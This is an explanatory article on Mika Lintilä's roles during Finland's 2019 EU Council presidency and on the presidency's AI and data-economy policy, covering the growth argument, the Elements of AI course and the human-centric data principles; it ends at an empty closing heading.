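# Mika Lintilä, Finland's 2019 EU presidency and European AI policy

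## Lintilä's posts in 2019 and who chaired the Council

Mika Lintilä is a Finnish politician of the Centre Party who has sat in the Finnish parliament since 1999 and held ministerial posts from the end of 2016 to June 2023. Finland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from 1 July to 31 December 2019. In the Council, ministers from the member states debate policy and adopt laws, with different ministers attending depending on the subject. The presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the country holding it chairs most of the meetings and steers their agendas. Finland's priorities included artificial intelligence (AI) and the data economy, which is economic activity built on collecting, sharing and using data. The EU had no law on AI at the time. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed one in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as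 the AI Act.

Lintilä was finance minister for nearly all of the presidency and chaired ECOFIN, the Council meetings of economic and finance ministers. Two other Finnish ministers, Timo Harakka and Katri Kulmuni, chaired the Competitiveness Council, which covers the internal market, industry, research and space. Some accounts of these months wrongly name Lintilä as chair of the EU's talks on competitiveness and industry.

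According to the Parliament of Finland's *Mika Lintilä* page, he was minister of economic affairs in Juha Sipilä's government from 29 December 2016 to 5 June 2019, minister of finance in Antti Rinne's from 6 June to 9 December 2019, and minister of economic affairs again, under Sanna Marin, from 10 December 2019 to 20 June 2023. Lists that end the first two terms on 6 June and 10 December count each handover day twice. Lintilä was finance minister for the first 162 of the presidency's 184 days and minister of economic affairs for the last 22, having swapped posts with Kulmuni when Rinne's government fell.

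The mix-up probably began on 6 February 2019, when Lintilä, then in his first term as economic affairs minister, spoke about industry and AI at the EU Industry Day in Brussels. Jyrki Katainen, Finland's European Commissioner, had invited him as "the Minister of Competitiveness of the future EU Presidency", according to Finland Abroad's *Industrial renewal is a key issue for European competitiveness*, a news item from the Finnish foreign service. The item dates the speech to 2016, which cannot be right because Lintilä only became a minister at the end of that year. The text of his speech, *Minister Mika Lintilä speech EU Industry Day* (2019), gives the correct date. In the speech, he said Finland would lead the Council from July but did not say he would chair any of its meetings.

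The label was a reasonable guess in February. But after the April election, Rinne formed a new government in June, and The Nomad Today listed Lintilä as minister of finance, Kulmuni as minister of economic affairs and Harakka as minister of employment. Someone who knows about the February invitation and the December appointment, but not Lintilä's six months as finance minister, could easily get his role during the presidency wrong.

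### What a presidency can and cannot do

A country, not one political leader, holds the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The Council's *What does holding the presidency of the Council of the EU mean?* opens with a list of common misconceptions, the first of which is that a single leader holds the post. The minister responsible for a subject at home normally chairs the Council's meetings on that subject, so about a dozen Finnish ministers shared the job during Finland's term.

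The presidency has a mostly procedural role. It plans and chairs the meetings of ministers, except those of foreign ministers, and of most of the groups of officials who prepare those meetings. It also suggests compromises when governments disagree, represents the Council before the other EU institutions, and negotiates the text of laws with the European Parliament. Presidencies work in threes on a common 18-month programme, so Finland set its agenda partly with Romania and Croatia.

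The presidency cannot propose a law. That right belongs to the Commission, and in most cases the Parliament and the Council both have to adopt its proposal, according to the European Citizens' Initiative's *EU competences* page. In the second half of 2019 the Commission had not yet proposed any AI law, so Finnish ministers had no draft to broker agreement on. Finland could put AI on an agenda, write the discussion paper, and ask ministers to adopt conclusions, which are political statements without legal force that often end by inviting the Commission to act.

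The Competitiveness Council of 28 November illustrates the limits of a chair's influence, even when a proposal exists. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019), ministers agreed on a directive letting consumers defend their rights collectively, so negotiations with the Parliament could begin. Finland also proposed a compromise text for a second directive, on multinationals disclosing their income tax, but could not gather enough support, chiefly because governments disputed the legal basis. The presidency could not force an agreement and said it would reflect on the best way forward.

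The Council of the European Union's *The presidency of the Council of the EU* says that the presidency is "by definition, neutral" and may not favour its own preferences. However, in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2019), Frank Häge, a political scientist at the University of Limerick, notes that although the presidency formally only chairs, member states have over time given it procedural powers over the agenda and deal-making, which the holder can potentially use for its own ends.

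On 29 October 2019, the Finnish Ministry of Education and Culture briefed parliament on the education ministers' meeting of 8 November. In its note, *Koulutusneuvosto 8.11.2019* (2019), the ministry wrote that Finland, as the chairing country, does not present its national positions. In the section on AI in education, under the heading "Finland's position", the ministry repeated that Finland would not speak on its own behalf, but added that Finland's aim had been to further discussion of human-centric, ethically sustainable AI in Europe. Finland had also written the questions for ministers to answer.

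Finland's presidency was neutral in meetings, where no Finnish minister was to argue for a national position, but much less so in choosing what the meetings discussed. Its papers are therefore weak evidence of Finland's own position on any disputed point about AI in 2019, but much better evidence of what Finland wanted other governments to discuss.

The influence that comes from setting the agenda is easy to overstate, though. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Finland's 2019 presidency of the Council of the European Union* points out that the rotating presidency has lost considerable visibility and influence because it no longer chairs the European Council, the separate body of EU heads of state and government. Many observers think that years of crises have made the European Council where the hardest political questions end up.

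### Who chaired which meeting

The table lists the relevant ECOFIN and Competitiveness meetings and the two education sessions of 8 November. The last column shows what the Council's account of each meeting includes about AI.

| Date in 2019 | Meeting | Chair | AI in the Council's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | ECOFIN | Lintilä | None |
| 26–27 September | Competitiveness Council | Harakka (industry), Kulmuni (research) | None |
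| 10 October | ECOFIN | Lintilä | None |
| 8 November | ECOFIN | Lintilä | None |
| 8 November, morning | Joint session of finance and education ministers | Lintilä | None |
| 8 November, afternoon | Education ministers | Li Andersson | A public debate on AI in education |
| 28–29 November | Competitiveness Council | Harakka and Kulmuni | A remark in the debate on space |
| 5 December | ECOFIN | Lintilä | One item in a list of financial technologies |

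The Council's record for November lists Harakka and Kulmuni as "Presidents", so they chaired that month. The evidence for September is less direct. The Council of the European Union's *Competitiveness Council, 26-27 September 2019* (2019) quotes Harakka on the results of the industry day and Kulmuni on those of the research day, but doesn't call either of them the chair. They almost certainly chaired in September too, since ministers spent both days on the presidency's September report about a long-term growth strategy and the same two people presided two months later.

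The Council of the European Union's *Education, Youth, Culture and Sport Council* (2019), a briefing from the day before the 8 November meeting, lists Lintilä as chair of the morning's joint debate on the quality and efficiency of education. It lists Andersson, the education minister, as chair of the afternoon session, which included the debate on AI. A summary of the day could easily link Lintilä to that debate by mistake.

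Lintilä was economic affairs minister again for 22 days in December and could have chaired a Competitiveness Council then, but almost certainly none met. At the session of 28–29 November, the Croatian delegation presented its programme for the following half-year in industry, space and research, as an incoming presidency usually does at the last meeting before it takes over. Lintilä did attend the competitiveness ministers' meeting on 27–28 February 2020, but Croatia held the presidency by then, and The Nomad Today reported that he went as Finland's representative.

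Finland's ministers divided the work in the same way at the European Parliament, where each minister of an incoming presidency presents plans to the committee for their field. The Parliament's *Finnish Presidency outlines priorities to EP committees* (2019) reports that Kulmuni told the industry committee in July about an industrial policy driven by the digital economy. Sanna Marin, then transport and communications minister, told the same committee that building citizens' trust in new technology such as AI should be a priority. AI also came up when Harakka met the internal market committee and when the justice minister, Anna-Maja Henriksson, met the legal affairs committee. The Parliament's summary of Lintilä's hearing on 4 September, which calls him "ECOFIN Chair", does not mention AI.

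### Lintilä's programme for the finance ministers

Lintilä's stated priority was climate change. "There are two words at the top our Presidency programme: climate change", he said in July, in a statement on the Council of the European Union's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council, 9 July 2019* (2019) page. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) for the same day gives the full programme, which also included stronger financial markets, simpler coordination of economic policy, simple and effective taxation, a better system for financing development abroad, and sound management of the EU budget.

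He gave more detail to the Parliament's economic committee on 4 September. According to Agence Europe's *Mr Lintilä wants to make progress on fronts of deepening EMU, taxation*, he wanted to continue technical work on a common European deposit insurance scheme and to open negotiations with the Parliament on rules for crowdfunding and for the market in banks' bad loans. He hoped that governments would agree in the autumn on a classification of sustainable investments. Much of the session was about taxation, including value added tax, excise duties and a tax on financial transactions. On taxing digital companies, he said that "tax solutions should apply globally", which meant waiting for talks at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on new rules for where such companies pay tax and on a minimum rate.

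Ministers made progress on a fair amount of this. In November ECOFIN agreed its position on lighter VAT rules for small firms and on using payment data to catch VAT fraud in online trade. It also took stock of the OECD talks. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) for 8 November records that Finland had by then held six rounds of technical discussion on them. In December ministers backed an update of the EU's energy tax rules and approved a work plan on climate for their own future meetings. In a joint declaration clearly aimed at Facebook's Libra project, they and the Commission said that no global "stablecoin" (a digital currency pegged to other assets) should start up in the EU until regulators had dealt with its risks.

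The records of these meetings hardly mention AI. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) for 10 October covers money laundering, development finance and the climate, but not AI. AI is also absent from the records of the July and November sessions and from the main record of 5 December, the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) for that day. It appears only in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the Deepening of the Capital Markets Union* (2019), a text on joining up Europe's markets for shares and bonds that ministers adopted at the December meeting. In paragraph 15, they call for an EU-wide and, where possible, globally coordinated approach to technologies in finance, including crypto-assets, distributed ledgers, open data and artificial intelligence. They also call for "technology neutral" regulation,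 meaning rules that apply to a financial activity whatever tools a firm uses to carry it out. This amounts to very little as a statement on AI policy, and it would be a stretch to credit the mention of AI to Lintilä personally, since 28 governments had approved the list.

### EU policy on AI in the middle of 2019

When Finland took over the presidency, the EU had a strategy for AI, a plan for investing in it and a set of ethical guidelines, none of them legally binding. The Commission published the strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018. It aimed to raise investment in AI and its use across the economy, prepare workers and schools for the changes AI would bring, and provide a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Commission wanted public and private investment in the EU to reach at least €20 billion in total by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over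 the following decade. In December 2018 it published the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which it had drawn up with the member states. The plan set out joint action on research, data, skills and investment, and encouraged every government to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019.

The third document, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, did the most to establish the vocabulary. In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, which published the guidelines in April 2019. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust throughout the system's life. The system must comply with all applicable laws and respect ethical principles and values. It must also be robust both technically and socially, because a system can do harm by accident even when its makers mean well.

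From this the experts derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed choices about a system and step in when necessary;
- technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance, which covers the quality of data as well as its protection;
- transparency, meaning that people can trace and explain a system's decisions and know when they are dealing with a machine;
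- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, including audits and a way to obtain redress.

The guidelines mostly do not cover the first component, lawfulness. The experts assumed that developers would obey existing law, such as the EU's data protection regulation, and gave voluntary advice on the other two. The group attached a checklist to help organisations apply the seven requirements. From late June to 1 December 2019, a period that covered most of Finland's presidency, it collected reports from organisations that had tried the checklist.

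## AI as a source of European growth

Lintilä presented AI mainly as a way for European companies to become more productive and compete abroad. He set out this view in two magazine articles and a speech, all from his first term as economic affairs minister, before Finland's presidency began.

### Lintilä's argument

The first article, Lintilä's *Artificial intelligence will enable a smarter and cleaner Europe*, dates from around mid-2017. He wrote that data was one of the most valuable raw materials but that companies underused it. Cheaper computing and better algorithms, he wrote, were about to change this. He expected factories to use AI to support decisions and save energy and materials, and a bigger effect in services, where AI would take over well-defined office tasks and some dealings with customers. He also cited a forecast by the consultancies Accenture and Frontier Economics that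 effective use of AI could double the growth rate of many EU countries.

Lintilä acknowledged that this could be disruptive. He gave estimates that machines could already do 25% to 40% of existing tasks, stressing that these were tasks, not whole jobs. He asked how AI would change the amount of work, what retraining people would need and what would happen to welfare systems, but left the answers to a task force he had just appointed. That group steered Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme, which aimed to make the country a leader in applying AI. The programme's final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2019), lists eleven lines of action. Most are about business, data, expertise and public services, but one is about changes in work and another is about keeping AI "trust-based" and "human-centric".

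The second article, Lintilä's *The Finnish initiative on AI startups*, is undated, but he probably wrote it in 2018 or early 2019, since he cites investment figures for 2017 and signs as economic affairs minister. He argued that getting existing companies to adopt AI was important but not enough. An established firm often uses AI to do its current work more cheaply, while a small company that builds its business on AI from the start may create a new service or disrupt an industry. Europe therefore also needed good conditions for companies "born in the AI era".

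Lintilä described what Finland was doing to support businesses. Business Finland, the state agency that funds innovation and promotes exports, had an AI programme offering money, contacts and export services. VAKE, a new state investment company, would put money from state-owned shares into AI and the platform economy (businesses that connect users through a shared online service). A new startup permit let founders from outside the EU live in Finland while they built companies that could grow quickly internationally.

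To show that Finland was good at this, Lintilä wrote that its startups and young growth companies had attracted €208 million of foreign financing in 2017, ten times the figure for 2010. Finland also ranked first in Europe for venture capital investment as a share of GDP between 2013 and 2017. But these numbers cover young companies of every kind, so they are weak evidence about AI. VAKE and the startup permit were also too new to have affected them much.

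Lintilä made the argument most briefly at the EU Industry Day on 6 February 2019. According to the agenda in the European Commission's *Third EU Industry Days* (2019), he shared a 20-minute slot with Niculae Bădălău, the economy minister of Romania, which then held the presidency. Lintilä called AI "an accelerator for value creation" and said Europe had to embrace it fully. He wanted the idea of the single market to cover data and online platforms as well as trade in goods. He also wanted EU research and digital programmes to help companies adopt digital and low-carbon technology, and member states to invest in skills. He linked AI to climate policy because a circular economy, which reuses materials instead of discarding them, would need better use of data. He gave no estimate of the size of the AI market, and the only market figure he cited was for batteries, at up to €250 billion a year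 from 2025.

Parts of the speech were standard Brussels language. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation of the Competitiveness Council on 18-19 February 2019* (2019), Romania's background paper for the next meeting of competitiveness ministers, is dated the day before the speech. It contains near-identical sentences on AI being essential to "the EU's economic success" and on helping companies reach global value chains. Member state officials had been preparing the meeting since January, so Lintilä's speechwriters probably borrowed from a draft already in circulation.

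Neither the speech nor the startup article discusses AI ethics or harm that AI might cause, although Finland had a position on them. A week before the speech, Maikki Sipinen, an official in Lintilä's ministry, set out Finland's official view of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI in *Komission tiedonanto* (2019). The paper puts the case for growth, data and skills first, but Finland also wanted AI to respect fundamental rights and people to be better able to understand automated decisions, and it wanted action against discriminatory effects. Lintilä may have left this out because he was addressing an industry audience and had about ten minutes. But these topics were relevant to the event, since participants in a session on industrial AI later that day discussed job losses and ethical guidelines.

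### What the Council agreed in February 2019

On 18 February, the Competitiveness Council debated AI's effect on European industry and adopted conclusions on the Coordinated Plan. Lintilä was the obvious minister to represent Finland, but the Council of the European Union's *Competitiveness Council, 18-19/02/2019* (2019) names only the Romanian ministers, so it does not show whether he attended.

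Ministers adopted the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019), which has much in common with Lintilä's speech. They called for more investment in AI, faster transfer of research to companies, and help for small firms that wanted to test AI. They also wanted "trusted common European data spaces", in which organisations could share data under agreed rules, and more teaching about AI at all levels of education.

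They were more open about the problems than Lintilä had been in his speech. They said that AI would disrupt the labour market and that Europe was short of engineers and AI specialists. They asked for a review, where appropriate, of EU laws on safety, privacy and liability, including how these laws deal with decisions made without human involvement. They also described ethics as a possible competitive advantage for European industry.

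The conclusions contain no spending commitment. Romania's background paper had repeated the Commission's investment target of €20 billion a year, but the final text left it out. Governments were still negotiating the EU budget for 2021–2027 and stated that the conclusions did not prejudge the result. The Agence Europe report *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence* (2019) describes the support as unanimous, but adds that some countries, such as Ireland, seemed likely to miss the mid-2019 deadline for a national AI strategy. Governments probably found it easy to agree that AI would bring growth because doing so did not commit them to any spending.

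### The growth argument in Finland's presidency programme

In June 2019 the final report of Finland's AI programme recommended making the digital economy a key theme of the country's coming presidency of the Council of the European Union. The government's programme for the six-month presidency, *Sustainable Europe* (2019), gave it a prominent place, listing digitalisation, AI and the data and platform economy as "key drivers" of productivity, growth, employment, prosperity and wellbeing. Finland wanted Europe to lead the world in the digital economy and expected significant business opportunities in health and transport.

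The programme calls for an "increasingly holistic and forward-looking approach" to the single market, which is close to Lintilä's request in February for a "more holistic and forward-looking" single market. Finland had changed government in between, so the phrase most likely came from officials who worked for both governments. This suggests that the growth argument was established Finnish policy rather than Lintilä's personal project.

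The programme adds a "competitive, human-driven data economy", which was absent from Lintilä's speech. Finland wanted data to be easier to obtain, combine and use, while respecting people's rights and privacy. The passage is in the chapter on competitiveness and gives an economic reason, that new digital services and AI depend on data. In the section on defence, Finland also promised to promote discussion of AI and said that Europeans needed to be "frontrunners" in exploiting its economic potential.

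Researchers at FCAI, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, welcomed the programme. The centre's director, Samuel Kaski, pointed to the large sums China and the United States were investing in AI research. FCAI warned that Finland and the rest of Europe would lose talented people abroad if they responded too late.

### Education spending and AI in schools

The presidency could act on skills more easily than on any other part of the growth argument. On 8 November 2019, Lintilä chaired the first joint debate between finance and education ministers, which was about education. The debate did not cover AI, but it was relevant to his argument because training people to use new technology costs money, and finance ministers have a large say in how much is available.

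The Agence Europe report *EU ministers divided on need for more or better investment* describes two camps. Germany, the Netherlands and Austria wanted governments to spend existing money better, and the Dutch called for an end to ineffective spending. France agreed that efficiency mattered but said spending on education also had to rise. Italy's finance minister, Roberto Gualtieri, wanted EU fiscal rules that made such increases easier. Tibor Navracsics, the education commissioner, asked whether average spending of 4.6% of GDP was enough. His colleague Valdis Dombrovskis said that more efficient public spending could bring welfare gains equivalent to 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points of GDP.

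The debate lasted three hours and ended without a decision on money. Both Agence Europe and the Council of the European Union's *Education, Youth, Culture and Sport Council (Education), 08/11/2019* (2019) quote Finland's education minister, Li Andersson, on the debate's importance. Neither quotes Lintilä, so his chairing reveals little about which side he favoured.

The education ministers then discussed AI without Lintilä. They saw a need to bring AI into education and training, start teaching coding early, and encourage interdisciplinary studies, according to *Council stresses education's strategic importance*, by SwissCore, a Brussels office that represents Swiss research and education. The ministers also stressed data protection, ethics and measures against misuse. Lintilä wrote in his startup article that Finland's national curriculum already included algorithmic thinking from the age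 of six.

### Elements of AI

Finland's most concrete contribution on skills was Elements of AI, a free online course. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor had created it in 2018 to teach the basics to people with no knowledge of AI or programming. On 10 December 2019, at a meeting of EU employment ministers in Brussels, Finland announced that it would offer the course in every official EU language. The University of Helsinki (2019) valued the initiative at over €1.5 million.

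At the EU Industry Day in February, Ineke Dezentjé Hamming-Bluemink, head of a Dutch technology employers' organisation, had suggested a free AI course for all Europeans about an hour before Lintilä spoke. She mentioned that Finland and the Netherlands already had such courses. Lintilä's speech included no such proposal, but there is no sign that Finland got the idea from her.

Timo Harakka spoke for the offer as employment minister. Labmate Online's *EU Citizens Offered Access to Online AI Course* (2020) quotes him on the offer's three goals: to give people digital skills, improve practical understanding of AI and strengthen Europe's digital leadership. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment provided the initial funding. Lintilä returned to that ministry on the day of the announcement, so he deserves little direct credit. He later praised the course in a government release from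 around the end of 2021, Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, saying it helped Finland and Europe "lead digital and technological development".

Finland's target was to train 1% of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people excluding the United Kingdom. The pandemic delayed the launch in many countries. Latvia started first, in May 2020. The University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries* dates the last launches among those 22 countries, in Spain and Slovenia, to April 2021.

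The course became popular but almost certainly missed the target. Birgit Aschemann reports in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that more than 2 million people from over 170 countries had registered as of July 2026. That is less than half the number Finland wanted from the EU alone, and many who register never finish. An early count in The Nomad Today put the completion rate at 15.9%. In Czechia, 11,498 of the 37,288 people who enrolled, or about 31%, earned a certificate, according to *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*.

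The government's release reports better results, with more than 2% of Finns having attended the course and almost 1% of Croatians having completed it. The Croatian figure looks too high, because it would mean nearly 40,000 completions and The Nomad Today had earlier counted only about 21,000 enrolments there. The release probably counted people who had signed up.

Even if the course had met its target, its effect on growth would have been hard to detect. In February, ministers had described a shortage of engineers and AI specialists, and an introductory course does not train those. It could help indirectly, by making employees and managers more willing to try AI and better at judging what it can do. It also cost only €1.5 million, or about 33 cents for each person Finland hoped to reach.

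### Has AI raised growth?

The forecast that Lintilä cited in 2017 also had a version for Finland. Business Finland used it to promote the country to investors, writing that successful use of AI could double Finland's economic growth rate by 2035. Doubling annual growth from 1% to 2%, for example, would make an economy about 37% larger after 16 years instead of about 17%.

The forecast is hard to test. It compares growth with AI to growth in a hypothetical economy without it, which nobody can observe. It also depends on countries using AI "successfully" or "effectively", so if growth stays low, a defender can always reply that companies did not use AI well enough.

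It is easier to measure whether companies use AI at all, and Finland appears to be well ahead. MyHelsinki's *Europe's leading hub for AI innovation and R&D* states that 66% of companies in Finland use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, compared with an EU average of 37%. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a city's promotional page that does not name the survey behind them. Even a real lead would not show that Lintilä's programme worked, because, as he pointed out, Finland already had a highly digitalised economy and decades of AI research.

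These percentages also do not measure productivity. A company counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has a few employees who draft emails with a chatbot. Lintilä's argument depended on the first kind of use, especially by new companies. A better test would be whether firms that adopt AI later produce more per hour worked than similar firms that do not.

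## Human-centric data and trustworthy AI

Finland's presidency often used "human-centric" and "trusted" or "trustworthy" together, but the words describe different things. In Finnish data policy, "human-centric" mostly means that people can see, move and manage the data about themselves. "Trustworthy", as the EU expert group's guidelines use it, refers to qualities of the AI system itself. The presidency gave both words practical content in a report to competitiveness ministers in September 2019 and in a set of principles for the data economy, released in Helsinki in November.

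The Finnish meaning of "human-centric" draws heavily on MyData, a movement that wants individuals to control their own data and companies to build services on that data with people's consent. MyData Global's *Finland leads Europe towards a fair data economy* reports that Rinne's government included the idea in its programme. The movement's Helsinki conference in September 2019 was an official side event of the presidency and drew 975 people from 46 countries, according to *Momentum of the MyData movement continues*, a news item from HIIT, a Helsinki computing research institute.

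The meaning of "human-centric" soon broadened. At a digital government conference in October, Finland presented "human-centric digital government" as a new concept. It included people's control over their data and public services that are always available and fit people's needs at different stages of life, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Government Conference (Helsinki, 22 October 2019)* (2019).

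### The September report

The report went to the Competitiveness Council of 26–27 September. Finland wrote it, but officials from all member states had discussed it in several working groups, so it shows both what Finland wanted and what it thought other governments would accept. The Council of the European Union's *Developing our economic base* (2019), which contains the report, invited ministers to treat its priorities as the core of the Commission's work for the next five years.

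Paragraphs 26 to 32 deal with the digital economy. They begin with economic growth, describing AI and automation as "pivotal tools" for competitiveness, and then list measures. Those on data include a roadmap for the rules on using and reusing it, EU guidelines on exchanging it fairly, and tools that let people control their data and move it securely between services. On AI, Finland wanted European research to keep pace with other leading regions, and the EU to become a "forerunner and role model in AI ethics".

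The report describes ethics and trust as a "competitive edge". To gain it, the EU would create incentives and mechanisms for companies and researchers to ensure human control and transparency, for example through traceability, explainability and interpretability. The report does not define these three terms. Traceability usually means that someone can reconstruct which data and steps led to a result. Explainability means giving the people affected reasons they can understand, and interpretability means that a person can follow how the model turns inputs into outputs. A bank with good logs might trace a refused loan to a particular data file but still be unable to explain the refusal to the customer.

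These paragraphs suggest incentives and say the EU could develop guidance for particular sectors, but they do not ask for binding rules on AI. They also propose "encouraging European citizens to trust the digitalising society" through transparent algorithms, human-centred data management and proper application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. More trust is a strange goal by itself, because people are better off distrusting a system that works badly. The proposal avoids this problem only if the algorithms really are transparent.

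### The Helsinki conference and the Ministry of Finance

Finland released its data principles at a conference on 25–26 November, which the ministries of Transport and Communications, Finance, and Education and Culture organised. The presidency called the principles "input for further work", according to the Council of the European Union's *High-Level Conference on the Data Economy in Helsinki, 25-26 November 2019* (2019). Agence Europe's *Conference in Helsinki discusses key data economy principles* reports that Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, told participants it was still an open question whether the principles should become law.

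The Ministry of Finance had two ministers that autumn. When the government took office, Finland Today (2019) listed Lintilä as minister of finance and Sirpa Paatero as minister of local government and ownership. Paatero opened the digital government conference in October and, according to the list of ministers in *Rinne Cabinet*, stayed in office until 29 November, three days after the data conference ended. She was therefore probably the minister responsible for the ministry's share of the work. The presidency's account of the data conference names no minister, and nothing credits Lintilä with the principles, though as head of the ministry he presumably knew about them.

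### What the six principles would require

*Principles for a human-centric, thriving and balanced data economy* has six headings: access, share, act, trust, innovate and learn. The text is abstract, so an example helps. Suppose a Finnish woman with diabetes wants to try a new app that would combine her medical records with readings from a glucose sensor, and decide automatically when to warn her and when to book her an appointment with a nurse.

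Under "access", the organisations that hold her data should let the app read it in machine-readable form, in real time if possible. The principles favour doing this through an API, an interface that lets one computer system request data from another. Each organisation would keep its data in one place and answer requests instead of distributing copies. People should have access "in practice, not just as legal rights", and companies should give each other the data they need on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

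Practice fell short of this. Laura Halenius of Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, wrote during the consultation on the principles that users of Kanta, Finland's national health record service, could print their data but not use it efficiently in other services. Sitra had run pilots with companies, and Halenius concluded in *Fair rules to improve the flow of data* that the principles were "far from working well in practice". She wanted the authorities to set up a testing environment, since passing a special law for each useful public database would be impractical.

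"Share" applies once the app can reach the data. The hospital and the sensor company must use compatible formats, or the app could misread a result recorded in a different unit. The principles recommend open standards and model contracts. A company that restricts sharing should have well-defined reasons, and public bodies should keep their requests for private data proportionate. Access also depends on a party's role, so the app might receive her glucose readings but her employer would not.

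"Act" is the most human-centric of the six. The woman should have tools that make it easy to give the app permission, see how it and any third parties use her data, and move to a competitor without being locked in. The app should also tell her that an algorithm is making decisions.

"Trust" concerns the app itself, which should be secure by design, keep logs and show why it did or did not warn her. Its developers should check whether the data behind it represent people like her, since an app built mostly on data from younger men could work badly for an older woman. Somebody should also be accountable if the app misses a dangerous reading, even if nobody intended the mistake.

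Under "Innovate", competition should be fair, so a small startup should be able to find the same kinds of data as the hospital's existing supplier and license them on the same terms. Under "Learn", people and organisations should update their skills. The woman would need to know what the app can and cannot detect, and the nurse would need to know when to overrule it. According to the principles, legislation, taxation and social security may also have to change.

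### Where control and trustworthiness come apart

An app could let the woman see every use of her records, withdraw permission at any time and take all her data with her, yet give warnings that were wrong a third of the time. It would be human-centric in the Finnish sense but not trustworthy. Another app could be accurate, secure and well explained but prevent her from taking her data when she wanted to leave, which would be close to the reverse.

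The two goals can also conflict, because more individual control over data can make a system less accurate or less fair. If many people refuse to share their health data, and they differ from those who agree, the remaining data become less representative and the app may get worse for those who refused. The principles say that their goals "can be balanced" but give no method for doing so.

The Netherlands raised a related limit when telecommunications ministers debated the data economy on 3 December. It said that a human-centric approach should not needlessly hold back applications where it matters less, such as autonomous functions in industry. A factory robot may use no personal data, in which case giving people control over their data does not apply, but the robot still has to be safe. *Televiestintäneuvosto 3.12.2019*, a Finnish report on the meeting (Kekäläinen, Lehtilä and colleagues,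 2019), lists nine other countries that stressed the importance of human-centric data use, including Germany, Italy and Poland.

### Which binding rules?

The passage in the principles that matters most for AI law is under "trust". It calls for a discussion of how machine decisions affect people's lives and "thereafter, what types of binding rules are in order". This wording postpones the choice of rules but suggests that there would be some.

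The presidency was more cautious in its paper for the December debate. The Council of the European Union's *European Union as a hub for ethical data use* (2019), dated a week before the conference, says it "remains to be seen" whether algorithms need mandatory or voluntary controls to make them more trustworthy, transparent and accountable. It says the need to prevent harm is greater in some sectors, such as self-driving vehicles, and suggests that new technology does not necessarily need new legislation. The presidency was bolder on data sharing, where it raised the possibility of a "regulatory push" in sectors such as health, energy and farming.

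When the two texts were written, the GDPR already gave people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects on them. The open question was what to add, particularly for systems that influence a decision without making it alone.

Ministers did not settle this in their debate, which Croatia chaired at Finland's request because Finland's minister could not attend. About a dozen countries wanted more data sharing between companies, but Kekäläinen and colleagues report that some were ready to make it compulsory while others preferred incentives. Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Czechia and Belgium wanted a regulatory framework for data only where needed. The presidency had asked ministers directly about algorithms, but the Finnish report records only one specific AI proposal from a government, Malta's call for certificates.

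### CCIA's objections and the final text

Finland had put a draft of the principles online in September and invited anyone to rate and comment on them. Among those who replied was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members then included Amazon, Facebook and Google. These companies had an interest in the outcome because they held much of the data that others might want. CCIA's *Response to the EU Finnish Presidency Consultation on the Data Economy Principles* (2019), dated 29 October, covers five of the six principles, leaving out "learn". CCIA rated "trust" as the most important, at four out of five, and the other four at three. It considered "trust" and "act" feasible, but not "access", "share" or "innovate".

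CCIA objected mainly to access by default, which it took to mean that anyone could obtain any data held by a company, authority or individual. It proposed access on a "need-to-access" basis, with data holders free to choose how to share. CCIA's reading of the draft was uncharitable, because the draft tied access to "various access rights". But the draft gave little detail on what would limit those rights, and CCIA had a fair point that some datasets contain trade secrets or required costly investment.

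CCIA also objected to applying fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms to data. These terms come from licensing, especially of patents that companies need in order to follow a technical standard. CCIA argued that using them for data would imply that whoever holds data owns intellectual property in it, and that researchers might then need a licence to analyse data they could otherwise use freely. Finland wanted the opposite, since its principles call for rights to use data in place of exclusive ownership. The risk was still real, because a duty to license data on fair terms can suggest that the holder has an exclusive right to it.

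CCIA also disliked the rule that data should be stored only once. It thought this implied a central store that others could only consult remotely, which would not suit downloads or blockchains, where many computers hold copies of the same record. Finland does not seem to have meant a central store, though the draft did not make this clear. Slides by Lotta Engdahl of the Finnish transport ministry, *Data Economy towards human-centric, thriving and balanced data economy in EU* (2020), show companies and public bodies each keeping their own data and sharing it through their own interfaces.

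| Point | Draft quoted by CCIA | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Respect for the rights of individuals and businesses | Also protects privacy, property and secrecy |
| Fair terms | For the "necessary data of each sector" | For necessary business-to-business data |
| Storing data once | To make access easy and data timely | Kept, as part of "decentralised data solutions" |
| Who gets access | No statement on equal access | Not all parties need equal access; it depends on their roles |
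| Machine decisions | Transparency about automated decisions | Also calls for a discussion of binding rules |

Several of these changes address CCIA's complaints, but CCIA may not have caused them. Many others could comment, and some of the ideas were not new. Agence Europe's *Finnish Presidency of Council of the EU consults on data economy*, which probably appeared a few days before CCIA replied, quotes a statement on the consultation website that access to private data must not compromise privacy, property or secrecy. Finland moved that protection into the access principle. It also kept access by default, fair terms and single storage, the three things CCIA had objected to most directly.

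### Does trust pay?

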